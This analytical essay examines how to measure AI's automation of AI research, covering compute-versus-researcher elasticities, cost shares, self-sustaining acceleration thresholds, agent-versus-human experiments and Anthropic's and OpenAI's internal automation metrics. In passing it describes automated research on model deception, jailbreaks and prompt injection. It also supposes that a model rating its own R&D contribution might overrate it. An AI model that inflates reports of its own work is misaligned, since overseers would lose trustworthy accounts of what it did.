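*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) avoids the problem of prices by comparing research teams directly. For each of 151 computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021, it estimates the compute used, the skill of the research team and the improvement over earlier models. Its measure of skill comes from a neural network trained on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict a paper's citations and the standing of its journal or conference from its authors' records.

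In the combined data, 1 percent more compute was associated with 0.15 to 0.18 percent faster progress, and 1 percent more human skill with about 0.3 percent. The elasticity of substitution between compute and skill was close to 1, roughly midway between the highest and lowest later estimates and consistent with the 0.89 figure. Besiroglu and colleagues used an approximation that is most accurate when the elasticity is near 1, so it may be unreliable for values far from 1. Their skill measure also has no natural unit, and the experiments are much smaller than those of today's labs.

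All of these estimates concern human researchers. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did no research before 2025. That was reasonable for most of their period, but it means their results don't show how well AI labour replaces human labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, needs that quantity and notes that nobody has estimated it. He uses a value of 0.61 from Epoch AI's GATE model, with a range from 0 to 0.83. The two estimates from the four labs are only indirect evidence. The estimate of −0.10 supports the bottom of the range, although, unlike the other, it contains no information about research compute. The estimate of 2.58 lies outside the range because his model requires research tasks to be complements.

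The choice of elasticity makes little difference to Tadepalli's main result. In his model, AI progress can keep accelerating without more chips or researchers only if two things grow fast enough: the range of research tasks AI can do, and the work it does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do. The elasticity affects only the first condition, which is met when its value is above 1. His central estimate of that value is 3.45, and setting the elasticity to zero would lower it to about 1.35. But the model leaves out experimental compute, so the result doesn't show whether a shortage of experiments would hold back a lab full of AI researchers.

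### What a share of spending reveals

A lab's budget can show how much each input contributes to research, even without a long series of prices. Suppose a lab spends $70 million on compute and $30 million on researchers. (These figures, and those for other unnamed labs below, are invented.) If it has chosen the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on either input buys the same amount of research; otherwise the lab could save money by shifting spending between them. One percent more compute costs $700,000 and one percent more research labour costs $300,000, so the extra compute must add 7/3 as much research as the extra labour. If one percent more of both produces one percent more research, compute adds 0.7 percent and labour adds 0.3 percent. Each input's elasticity, the percentage change in research from one percent more of that input, then equals its share of costs.

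Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive the rule for any number of inputs. A lab that minimises its costs sets each input's price in proportion to what one more unit adds to research:

price of input i = μ × extra research from one more unit of i

The factor μ is the same for every input. Multiplying both sides by the quantity of the input gives the spending on it, and dividing by total spending cancels μ:

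cost share of i = (extra research from one more unit of i × quantity of i) ÷ (sum of the same product for all inputs)

With constant returns to scale, the sum on the right equals total research, which leaves the elasticity of research with respect to input i.

The rule fails if the lab hasn't chosen the cheapest mix of inputs. Cunningham and colleagues point out that, in that case, spending shares still show what the lab believes each input contributes. A lab that overrates big experiments will spend too much on them, and its spending shares will overstate how productive they are.

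It also fails if the price in the accounts differs from the true cost of using a little more. Suppose a lab spends $50 million on chips and $30 million on researchers, but can't get more chips and would pay three times the price for them. Compute's share is 63 percent in the accounts, but would be 83 percent if the lab valued its chips at that higher price. The accounts can also understate the cost of researchers, which makes compute's share look too high. If hiring one more researcher forces a lab to raise everyone's salary, that researcher costs the lab more than her pay.

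Even when the rule holds, it applies only to small changes. A compute share of 70 percent doesn't determine how much research would increase if compute doubled, because the share changes with the mix of compute and researchers unless the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1. Cost shares therefore can't replace an estimate of σ.

They can still show how fast total research effort is growing. Under the rule, its growth rate is the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by cost share. Tadepalli cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending and grows 3.7-fold a year, while OpenAI's staff grows about 2.3-fold. In logarithms, the weighted average is 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15, so research effort grows about 3.2-fold a year, compared with 2.3-fold if only staff are counted.

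### The known shares and the missing one

Cunningham and colleagues collected the available estimates for each input.

| Input | Share | Growth | What outsiders would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model | Total staff at frontier labs grows two- to threefold a year | Separate figures for researchers and other staff |
| Experimental compute | About 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 | No direct estimate; the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year | Its share of total research spending |
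| Research inference compute | No estimate | No general estimate | Both figures |

The 90 percent comes from Epoch AI and covers all training that didn't directly produce a released model. Other researchers found similar proportions at Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of language models. These figures are hard to reconcile with Whitfill and Wu's research-to-training ratio of one third. If final training runs used only 10 percent of R&D compute, research used nine times as much as training, which is 27 times their ratio. The two estimates may be based on different definitions of research and training. An error in the ratio wouldn't affect their elasticities if the true ratio were constant, but such a large disagreement about a single year is a reason to doubt that anyone knows how the ratio changed over ten years.

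The missing figures for research inference compute are the ones most directly related to automation. Cunningham and colleagues quote one recent clue, from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6 in July 2026. The company reported that the share of its research compute that went to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. (This means running AI systems that write code for OpenAI's own staff.)

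The share of OpenAI's research compute used by coding agents grew a hundredfold, but that growth is consistent with almost any final level. The share can't exceed 100 percent, so it must have started at 1 percent or less. It could have risen from 0.01 percent to 1 percent, which would still be very little, or from 0.3 percent to 30 percent, which would make coding agents one of the main uses.

Inference's share of research spending affects estimates of total research effort. Suppose staff and experimental compute both grow threefold a year while research inference compute grows 100-fold in six months. Without counting inference, research effort grows by a factor of 1.7 over those six months. If inference makes up 1 percent of research spending on average, the factor is 1.8, and if it makes up 5 percent, the factor is 2.1. In the 5 percent case, inference would account for almost a third of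 the growth despite its small share of spending.

Rapid growth in research inference compute is better evidence of automation than growth in a lab's total computing bill, because a lab that runs agents on its chips must believe their work is worth more than the experiments the same chips could have run. But this growth doesn't show how much human work the agents replaced. Researchers may be asking for many more attempts at the same task, or running tests nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

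### Capital share as an indicator

Chan and colleagues propose that labs track the capital share of their research spending, the fraction that goes to compute and other capital rather than people. This share should rise if AI takes over research tasks. They also propose that labs track how they divide their compute among different uses. They consider both measures relatively straightforward for companies to track, and suggest that governments could collect them confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Outsiders can try to estimate the division of compute from public sources, as Epoch AI did for OpenAI.

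The trouble with capital share is that it also rises when a lab trains bigger models. In the table, a lab starts with $300 million of staff costs and $700 million of compute for training and experiments. (Amounts are in millions of dollars.)

| Case | Staff | Training and experiments | Research inference | Capital share | Inference per dollar of staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 300 | 700 | 0 | 70% | $0 |
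| Bigger runs, no automation | 300 | 1,800 | 0 | 86% | $0 |
| AI replaces a fifth of the staff | 240 | 700 | 20 | 75% | $0.08 |
| The same, but remaining staff earn 50% more | 360 | 700 | 20 | 67% | $0.06 |

Capital share rises most in the lab that automated nothing. It falls in the last case, where AI replaced a fifth of the staff and the remaining staff became more valuable, as theory predicts for people who do bottleneck tasks. Excluding the final training run would improve the measure only a little, because bigger models also require bigger experiments.

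Cheaper chips can also raise or lower capital share, as cheaper monitoring did in the two-task lab. Suppose compute starts at half of spending and becomes ten times cheaper relative to labour. Its share rises to 97 percent if the elasticity of substitution is 2.58 and falls to 44 percent if it is 0.89. Interpreting the trend in capital share therefore requires knowing this elasticity, which economists haven't been able to estimate reliably.

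The last column shows spending on research inference per dollar of staff cost, which is positive only where AI is doing research. This ratio can fall when the same AI work becomes cheaper, so it is an incomplete measure. But a lab would reveal much more by reporting it along with the price it pays for inference than by reporting its capital share.

### How much better research a better model must produce

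Budgets also help to answer how far automation could speed up AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would become self-sustaining, meaning that it would accelerate even if a lab got no more researchers and no more compute. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. Three quantities determine whether this loop is strong enough:

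return to research × research gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. As algorithmic efficiency rises, a lab needs less training compute to reach the same capability. Cunningham and colleagues put the growth of both efficiency and research effort at about threefold a year, so the return is 1.

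They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale based on results from many benchmarks. They estimate that 1 percent more efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score, which gives a value of 6.5 for the last term. The loop sustains itself if the remaining term exceeds 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point has to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. At that threshold, a 1 percent efficiency gain would add 0.065 points, which would raise research effort by 1 percent, enough to produce the next 1 percent efficiency gain.

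One estimate of the actual figure comes from comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't established that AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold speed-up. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). A rate of 15 percent per point would have required a more than ninefold speed-up.

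Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation and think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The staff who reported it were also describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Research also needs compute, so a fourfold speed-up in people's work increases research by less than fourfold. If labour accounts for a third of research spending and the cost-share rule holds over such a large change, the speed-up raises research effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, which comes to about 3 percent per point.

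However, 9 percent is an average over 16 points, and the latest points may have added much more than the early ones. If each of the first twelve raised productivity by 4 percent, each of the last four would have had to raise it by about 26 percent, well above the threshold, to reach a fourfold total. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is growing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

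The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. It depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and the cited figures range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending on the scale of the models and which parts of development the figures cover. At 2.5-fold a year the threshold would be about 18 percent, but at tenfold it would be about 7 percent, and the estimated 9 percent would exceed it. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing which numbers matter than for deciding whether acceleration has begun.

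Spending on research inference gives another estimate of the gain per point. Cunningham and colleagues treat a better model as equivalent to more copies of a weaker one. Older data on the trade-off between training and inference suggest that one extra point is worth about 16 to 35 percent more inference compute. By the cost-share rule, one point then raises research productivity by roughly 0.15 to 0.3 times the share of research spending that goes to inference. If that share were 10 percent, the gain would be 1.5 to 3 percent. For the gain to reach the 15 percent threshold, inference would have to take up between half and all of a lab's research budget.

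This method probably understates the value of better models. Tadepalli objects to treating quality and quantity as interchangeable in research as a whole, because that implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If a new model can choose experiments well and its predecessor couldn't, no number of copies of the predecessor could have matched it. The lab's spending on the predecessor would then be a poor guide to what the new model adds.

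### Asking managers and randomising budgets

Labs could measure the trade-off between researchers and compute without waiting for prices to change. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make if they doubled only their researchers, only their compute, or both.

The answers would show whether researchers and compute are substitutes or complements. Suppose a manager expects 20 percent more progress from twice the researchers and 50 percent more from twice the compute. If the elasticity of substitution is 1, the gains multiply, and doubling both should give 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8 times as much progress. The inputs are substitutes if the manager expects less than that, and complements if the manager expects more, because each is then worth more when the other is plentiful.

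Doubling may be too small a change to give clear answers, though. The table shows how much research a lab would do, relative to its current level, if it increased only one of two equally important inputs.

| Elasticity of substitution | Twice as much of one input | Ten times as much of one input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 1.46 times | 4.3 times |

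Few managers could say reliably whether twice the compute would produce 33 or 46 percent more progress. The gap is much larger for a tenfold increase, but managers have less experience with changes of that size. They may also exaggerate the value of whatever they want more of, particularly if their answers could affect their budgets. A lab could check for this by comparing past forecasts with what happened when teams got more compute or people.

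A lab could avoid relying on opinions by randomly assigning its teams different amounts of research labour and experimental compute, then comparing their progress. Random assignment would prevent a general boom in AI or a team's talent for winning resources from biasing the results. Whitfill and Wu also plan to run randomised trials to estimate the elasticity.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that such an experiment would be expensive because a lab would have to withhold compute from some of its best teams. The lab may also have too few teams to average out the luck in research. And because teams share what they learn, a discovery by a well-funded team could help the others and make extra resources look less valuable than they are.

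One suggested way to make the test cheaper is to use AI labour instead of human labour. A lab could give some groups of agents ten times the inference budget, others ten times the experimental compute and others both, and repeat the test on many research problems. This would measure how well AI labour and experiments substitute for each other, which matters most for a lab that has automated much of its research. The result might not apply to human researchers, who may be better at learning from a few well-chosen experiments.

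## Experiments that set AI against people on research tasks

A lab can test directly how well AI replaces people at a single task, rather than infer it from its budget. It can give the same task to people, AI systems and mixed teams, vary the time or money each group gets, and compare the results. Several research groups have run parts of this experiment. AI systems now do better than skilled people on many automatically scored tasks, and can cost far less per hour to run. But when researchers gave AI agents two open-ended research questions, experts rejected both of the resulting papers.

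### How much AI spending replaces an hour of work

Suppose a researcher needs four hours to bring a piece of code up to a certain standard, and an AI system can reach the same standard with $20 of computing. (These figures, and later ones without a source, are invented.) At that standard, $5 of AI spending replaces an hour of human work. At a higher standard, the researcher might need eight hours and the AI $400, or $50 for each hour replaced. At a still higher standard, the AI might fail no matter how much the lab spends. A replacement rate is therefore hard to interpret unless we know the quality standard it applies to.

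Researchers can estimate the elasticity of substitution from mixed teams, for example by comparing three teams that use different mixes of people and AI but produce work of the same quality.

| Human hours | AI spending | AI spending per human hour | Cost of replacing each further hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $20 | $5 | – |
| 2 | $80 | $40 | $30 |
| 1 | $320 | $320 | $240 |

Cutting human time from four hours to two takes another $60 of AI, or $30 per hour saved, so a lab would do it if a researcher's time cost more than $30 an hour. Cutting it from two hours to one is worthwhile only if her time costs more than $240 an hour. The wage at which the lab would switch rises eightfold between the two steps, and so does AI spending per human hour, so the elasticity of substitution is 1.

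The data Cunningham and colleagues would like to see include the returns to spending on agents, people and mixed teams, preferably for real training problems. Existing studies usually provide one or two data points for people and a few more for AI, and they rarely include mixed teams.

### When checking costs more than the AI

At equal quality, the figure to compare with the cost of a person's work is the AI's cost per accepted result:

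cost per accepted result = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ share of attempts accepted

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports spending about $4 an hour on model fees for each AI researcher and paying human researchers $150 an hour. At those prices, if an agent takes an hour to write the code for an experiment, a researcher takes an hour to check it, and she accepts half of the attempts, each accepted result costs (4 + 150) / 0.5 = $308. Writing the code herself would take three hours and cost $450.

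| Change | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|
| None | $308 |
| The AI becomes free | $300 |
| She accepts 80% of attempts | $193 |
| Checking takes 15 minutes | $83 |
| Checking takes two hours | $608 |

Checking makes up $300 of the original $308, so even free AI would hardly reduce the cost. Better automatic tests that cut checking to 15 minutes would reduce it by almost three quarters. If checking took two hours, the lab would spend less by having people write the code, even though an AI attempt costs only $4.

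This assumes that the researcher finds every error. Suppose she accepts one in ten of the bad attempts. Out of 100 attempts, she then accepts 50 good ones and 5 bad ones. The cost per accepted result falls to 15,400 / 55 = $280, but only because the 5 bad results are counted as accepted. If each bad result later wastes $5,000 of experimental compute, that adds $455 per accepted result, for a total of $735. The AI is then more expensive than a person who makes no such mistakes.

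*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that undetected errors are a serious danger in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. Many alignment tasks are hard to supervise, so results could look compelling but contain systematic errors that both people and AI agents miss.

AI can do some of the checking. Anthropic found that an automated review of every code change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. But the company reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as its staff produce more code.

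### Tasks with an automatic score

Research results are easiest to check when a program can score them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, used this approach in RE-Bench, a benchmark of seven machine-learning engineering problems published in November 2024. METR gave human experts and AI agents the same time limits. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. AI was therefore a good substitute for only the first few hours of an expert's work.

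Those agents are long out of date. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several later tests in which agents beat experts, for example at optimising the training of small language models. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the test results that labs publish with new models. In these tests, the models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but they rarely solved complex debugging problems.

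That weakness matters for monitoring a training run, since diagnosing a stalled run is a debugging problem. Anthropic does describe a case where a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs and Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours, a task that would normally have taken two to three days. But this is a single success that the company chose to publish.

Anthropic also tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and that real training won't become 52 times faster.

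The only human figure is four to eight hours for a 4-fold speed-up, so we can say that Mythos Preview, with its 52-fold speed-up, replaces more than that much work on this task, but not how much more. A 4-fold speed-up is two doublings and a 52-fold speed-up is about 5.7, so at a constant pace per doubling a person would need between 11 and 23 hours. But people usually find the easy improvements first, so the later doublings would probably take longer, and some might be beyond most engineers. Anthropic's account also leaves out what the model's attempts cost.

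In a larger experiment from April 2026, Anthropic had AI agents work on an AI safety problem, how to get a weaker model to reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing.

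At $150 an hour, two people working 40 hours each would cost $12,000. On that assumption, the agents cost 50 percent more and closed four times as much of the gap. This comparison doesn't hold quality equal. To estimate the cost of replacing the two researchers, we'd need to know how much the agents had spent when they matched the researchers' 23 percent. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

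### AI researchers against one-shot human ideas

Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison on ten alignment failures, including deception and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests). Teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, proposed training methods and tried them on small models. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one chip. An automatic evaluator measured how much of the gap to perfect scores each method closed on several benchmarks, and rejected methods that made the model's general abilities significantly worse.

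For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it. Running five agents for that long at $4 an hour each costs about $128 in model fees, compared with up to $1,200 for a single human idea.

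This rate of substitution, about $16 of AI for each human hour, looks extremely good, but the people couldn't improve their ideas because they never saw the results. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 methods, so luck in the evaluations helps them. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents took longer, 8.6 hours on average. Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison.

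The best human and AI ideas for reducing deception were also similar. Both involved training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave without it. The agents' advantage may therefore have come largely from testing and refining many versions, which a person with the same chips and an automatic evaluator could also do, though more slowly.

Chen and colleagues also tested something close to a mixed team by comparing 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference to performance. In a further test on jailbreaks, giving each of five agents a different human idea made the team's early attempts more varied, but that advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. These results suggest that paying an expert to choose the starting point would be a waste of money on tasks like these. They don't show that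 human ideas are worthless, because all the agents had read the same published research. An expert who stepped in halfway through might be more useful, but nobody tested that.

Human judgment did matter in setting the goal. When one team had only a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model reads), its best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark but 2 percent and −12 percent on two related ones, which means the model became worse on the second. Someone had to choose and validate a better set of tests, and the $4 an hour doesn't include that work.

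Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to a frontier lab's own work, in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to reduce the same ten failures in an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It raised the alignment score to 65 percent in about 60 hours, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The score covers only those ten failures, so it doesn't show that the AI did most of the work of aligning a model.

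### Research questions without a score

Many research questions have no benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues studied two of them, taken from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the structure and control of a language model's personas. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data that differ from what it was built to handle. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 for model fees and a separate budget for chips. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

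The agents read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results without human help on the engineering. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators beforehand, and nearly all of them expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents went wrong mostly in their choice of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' early ideas, but they dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. An AI reviewer kept rejecting the drafts, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of trying another approach. Each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent, so more money wouldn't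 have helped much. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days but had most of the same problems.

Two rejections are weak evidence of the success rate, because agents that could write an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. How the agents failed is more informative, because they made the same errors of judgment in every run.

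A low success rate might still be good enough for a lab. Suppose each attempt by an AI agent costs $1,200 in model fees and takes an expert two days to review, at a cost of $2,400. If one attempt in ten succeeds, an accepted paper costs $36,000, not counting chips. Review accounts for most of that cost, and the reviewer spends 18 of every 20 days on papers that fail. A researcher who spent 500 hours on the same question would cost $75,000. On these assumptions, agents become cheaper than the researcher once about 5 percent of their papers are accepted.

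The reviewers may have been harsher because they knew that AI had written the papers and because they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The more important question is whether labs need this kind of research. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is much closer to the tasks agents already do well. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended questions.

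Anthropic tested whether models could choose the next step in a project better than researchers did. It collected 129 moments in real coding sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, and asked models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged which step was better. Mythos Preview beat the researcher 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 percent for the best model the previous November. In another 127 moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20 percent of the time.

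If those two percentages held generally, the model would choose better than researchers overall only if more than two thirds of the researchers' decisions were detours. A team of researchers and the model could do better than either alone if someone could recognise a detour before taking it.

### Developers who won't work without AI

The most direct way to measure what AI adds to a person's work is to randomize whether they can use it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025) did this for each of 246 tasks that 16 developers worked on in software projects they knew well. The developers took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20 percent.

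The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, so it is now out of date. The gap between the developers' impressions and their measured times is still a reason for caution about self-reported productivity, and Anthropic cites METR's research when it discounts its own staff's estimates.

In February 2026, METR announced that it was changing the experiment because developers were increasingly reluctant to take part or to submit tasks they might have to do without AI. That reluctance is evidence of how much they value AI. Suppose a developer turns down $100 to do a task with a 50 percent chance of having to work without AI. If she would gladly take the money with AI guaranteed, she must value having AI for the task at $200 or more. That value may reflect avoided boredom as well as saved time, since a developer may refuse to write routine code by hand even if she could do it just as quickly.

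A developer's refusal to submit some tasks also biases the results. Suppose developers have ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI saves 10 percent of the time on five of them and 60 percent on the other five, so the true average is 35 percent. If developers withhold the five tasks where AI helps most, the experiment will find a saving of only 10 percent. As AI gets better at a task, developers become less likely to submit it, so the estimate could stay flat even as AI's true value rises.

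Paying developers more to work without AI would bring some of these tasks back into the experiment, and the extra pay they demanded would show how much AI's help is worth to them. A lab could also compare this year's model with last year's, which staff would probably accept more readily than working without AI. This would show how much the newer model adds, but not how much AI contributes in total.

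### Freelance projects with a known price

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 freelance projects that people had completed, such as product designs, animations and data analyses, each with its brief, finished work, cost and hours. Evaluators compare the AI's version of each project with the human one and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. On average, the projects took people 28.9 hours and cost $633, or about $22 an hour.

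When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of projects. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so that score is useful mainly as a starting point. The index's method is still worth copying, because it also measures how far AI lowers the cost of the whole set of projects. For each project, Mazeika and colleagues take the cheaper of the human price and the cost of a successful AI version, and use the human price if every AI fails:

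fall in cost = 1 − (sum of the cheapest successful versions ÷ sum of the human prices)

Suppose people would charge $200, $200 and $2,000 for three projects, and AI completes one of the $200 projects for $10. AI has automated a third of the projects, but the total cost has fallen by only 8 percent, from $2,400 to $2,210.

Even that overstates the saving to a client who can't tell in advance which attempt will succeed. She pays $10 for AI to attempt each project, $40 to have each attempt checked, and $2,200 for people to do the two that fail. She spends $2,350 in total, a saving of 2 percent. A lab that applied the method to research tasks should include the cost of failed attempts and checking, particularly since researchers cost several times as much per hour as these freelancers.

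The index provides little evidence about AI research itself. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require interacting with other people or that evaluators couldn't easily judge on a web platform, such as back-end software development.

### The cost of the last few percent

Li and colleagues found that accuracy gets steadily more expensive, so a lab may do best to stop short of full automation. Suppose a lab's monitoring system classifies 10,000 alerts a year, and each error takes $50 of an engineer's time. Each halving of the error rate costs ten times as much as the one before.

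| Error rate | Cost of the AI | Cost of human work | Total | Total with 100,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,000 | $50,000 | $51,000 | $501,000 |
| 5% | $10,000 | $25,000 | $35,000 | $260,000 |
| 2.5% | $100,000 | $12,500 | $112,500 | $225,000 |

With 10,000 alerts, the lab should stop improving the system at an error rate of 5 percent and keep the engineer, but with 100,000 the more accurate system saves more than it costs. Even a lab that could easily build a specialised monitor for very large training runs may have too few of them to justify it.

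The example assumes that the engineer knows which alerts the AI got wrong. If she doesn't, she has to check all 10,000, whether the error rate is 10 percent or 2.5 percent. Greater accuracy then saves her no time until the lab trusts the system enough to stop checking, at which point she saves nearly all the time she spent on it. So automation might look stalled for years and then happen within a few months.

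Frontier labs may also get the last few percent more cheaply than other firms. They train better general-purpose models anyway, and a new model can halve the error rate without extra spending on a better monitor.

### What happens outside the experiment

Experimenters have to turn work into a defined task before they can assign it. In these studies, people chose the question and often supplied the benchmarks too. Much of a senior researcher's contribution in a lab comes earlier, when she notices that something is worth investigating. If she then spends two hours briefing an agent, that adds $300 at the earlier rate, which should be counted in the cost of the result along with checking.

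The studies also leave out most of the coordination between people. The 28 researchers in the alignment study submitted their ideas separately, and nobody had to persuade another team to give up its chips. Anthropic reports that its employees now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. An agent that writes twice as many good proposals may be worth little at such a company, although it would do very well in an experiment that scored each proposal separately.

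Labs may use AI less or more than an experiment's results suggest. A lab may keep people on a task that AI does more cheaply because it doesn't yet trust the results. It may also use AI for work that it would never have paid anyone to do. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to Anthropic's systems, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. At 2,000 hours a year and $150 an hour, that is $1.2 million of labour. But Anthropic cites the fixes as an example of work that wouldn't otherwise have happened, so they probably replaced little human labour.

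## Usage logs, time records and staff surveys inside AI companies

Only a lab's own records can show how much of its daily work goes to AI, because experiments measure how well AI does a task that someone has already defined and handed over. Anthropic and OpenAI published a good deal of this information in 2026. This is strong evidence that AI now writes most of Anthropic's code and that OpenAI's researchers increasingly use AI to monitor runs. The effect on research speed is much less clear, and neither company has published what it pays people for the same tasks.

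### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic released a prototype index of how much of its AI R&D Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, the company examined Slack messages and other internal work records and had its own models rate the work on Epoch's scale from 0 to 5. The share of work at level 4, where AI leads and a person supervises, rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent of the work in August was at level 3 or above, so at least 64 percent was at level 3, where Claude does large chunks under close direction. None of the work was at level 5, where AI needs little or no human involvement.

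The press accounts by Mint, Raj and Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, don't explain how Anthropic divided the work into tasks or how much weight it gave each one. These choices could matter a great deal. For example, about 6 percent of Anthropic's computing power for AI R&D went to safety work in a sample week in July, but the company cautioned that safety research can take a lot of people's time while using little compute. An index weighted by compute would therefore give safety work very little weight.

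If the weights follow the amount of work done, the index can also rise without AI taking over any work from people. Suppose AI led 1 of a lab's 100 pieces of work in February. (This example and the later ones about unnamed labs and engineers are invented.) That kind of work costs less with AI, so the lab does much more of it, and by August AI leads 35 of 134 pieces. The index has risen from 1 to 26 percent, but people still lead the same 99 pieces. Fixed weights would prevent this, but they would miss work that the lab had never done before.

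The jump may look more sudden than the underlying change because the measure counts work that passes a threshold. If Claude was already close to leading many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all from level 3 to level 4.

Using Claude to rate Claude's work is a more obvious weakness. A model might overrate its own contribution, or a newer model might apply the scale differently from an older one. Slack is also an uneven record, since people discuss problems more than work that goes smoothly. Having people rate a random sample of the same work would be a fairly easy way to find out how much this matters.

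Anthropic reported that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. That number is hard to compare with employee headcount, because one agent may be redesigning an experiment while another waits for a test to finish.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

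OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes of tasks that researchers gave to coding agents, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need for them. Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths, but in the last six months over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam interprets the data as showing that unaided performance was flat.

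Both readings can be right. Suppose agents succeed at 40 percent of tasks in January and need help with a quarter of those successes, then succeed at 60 percent in July but need help with half. The success rate has risen by 20 points, while the rate of success without help has stayed at 30 percent. The lab still benefits, because agents and people together now finish more tasks. How much it benefits depends on how long the interventions take. Typing "use the other dataset" takes a researcher ten seconds, while finding a subtle bug may take a whole afternoon.

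OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. These probably include many open-ended questions, so the success rates may be too high for research as a whole. Researchers also choose what to delegate. If they give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, success rates will understate the improvement, even if the new tasks would take a person as long as the old ones.

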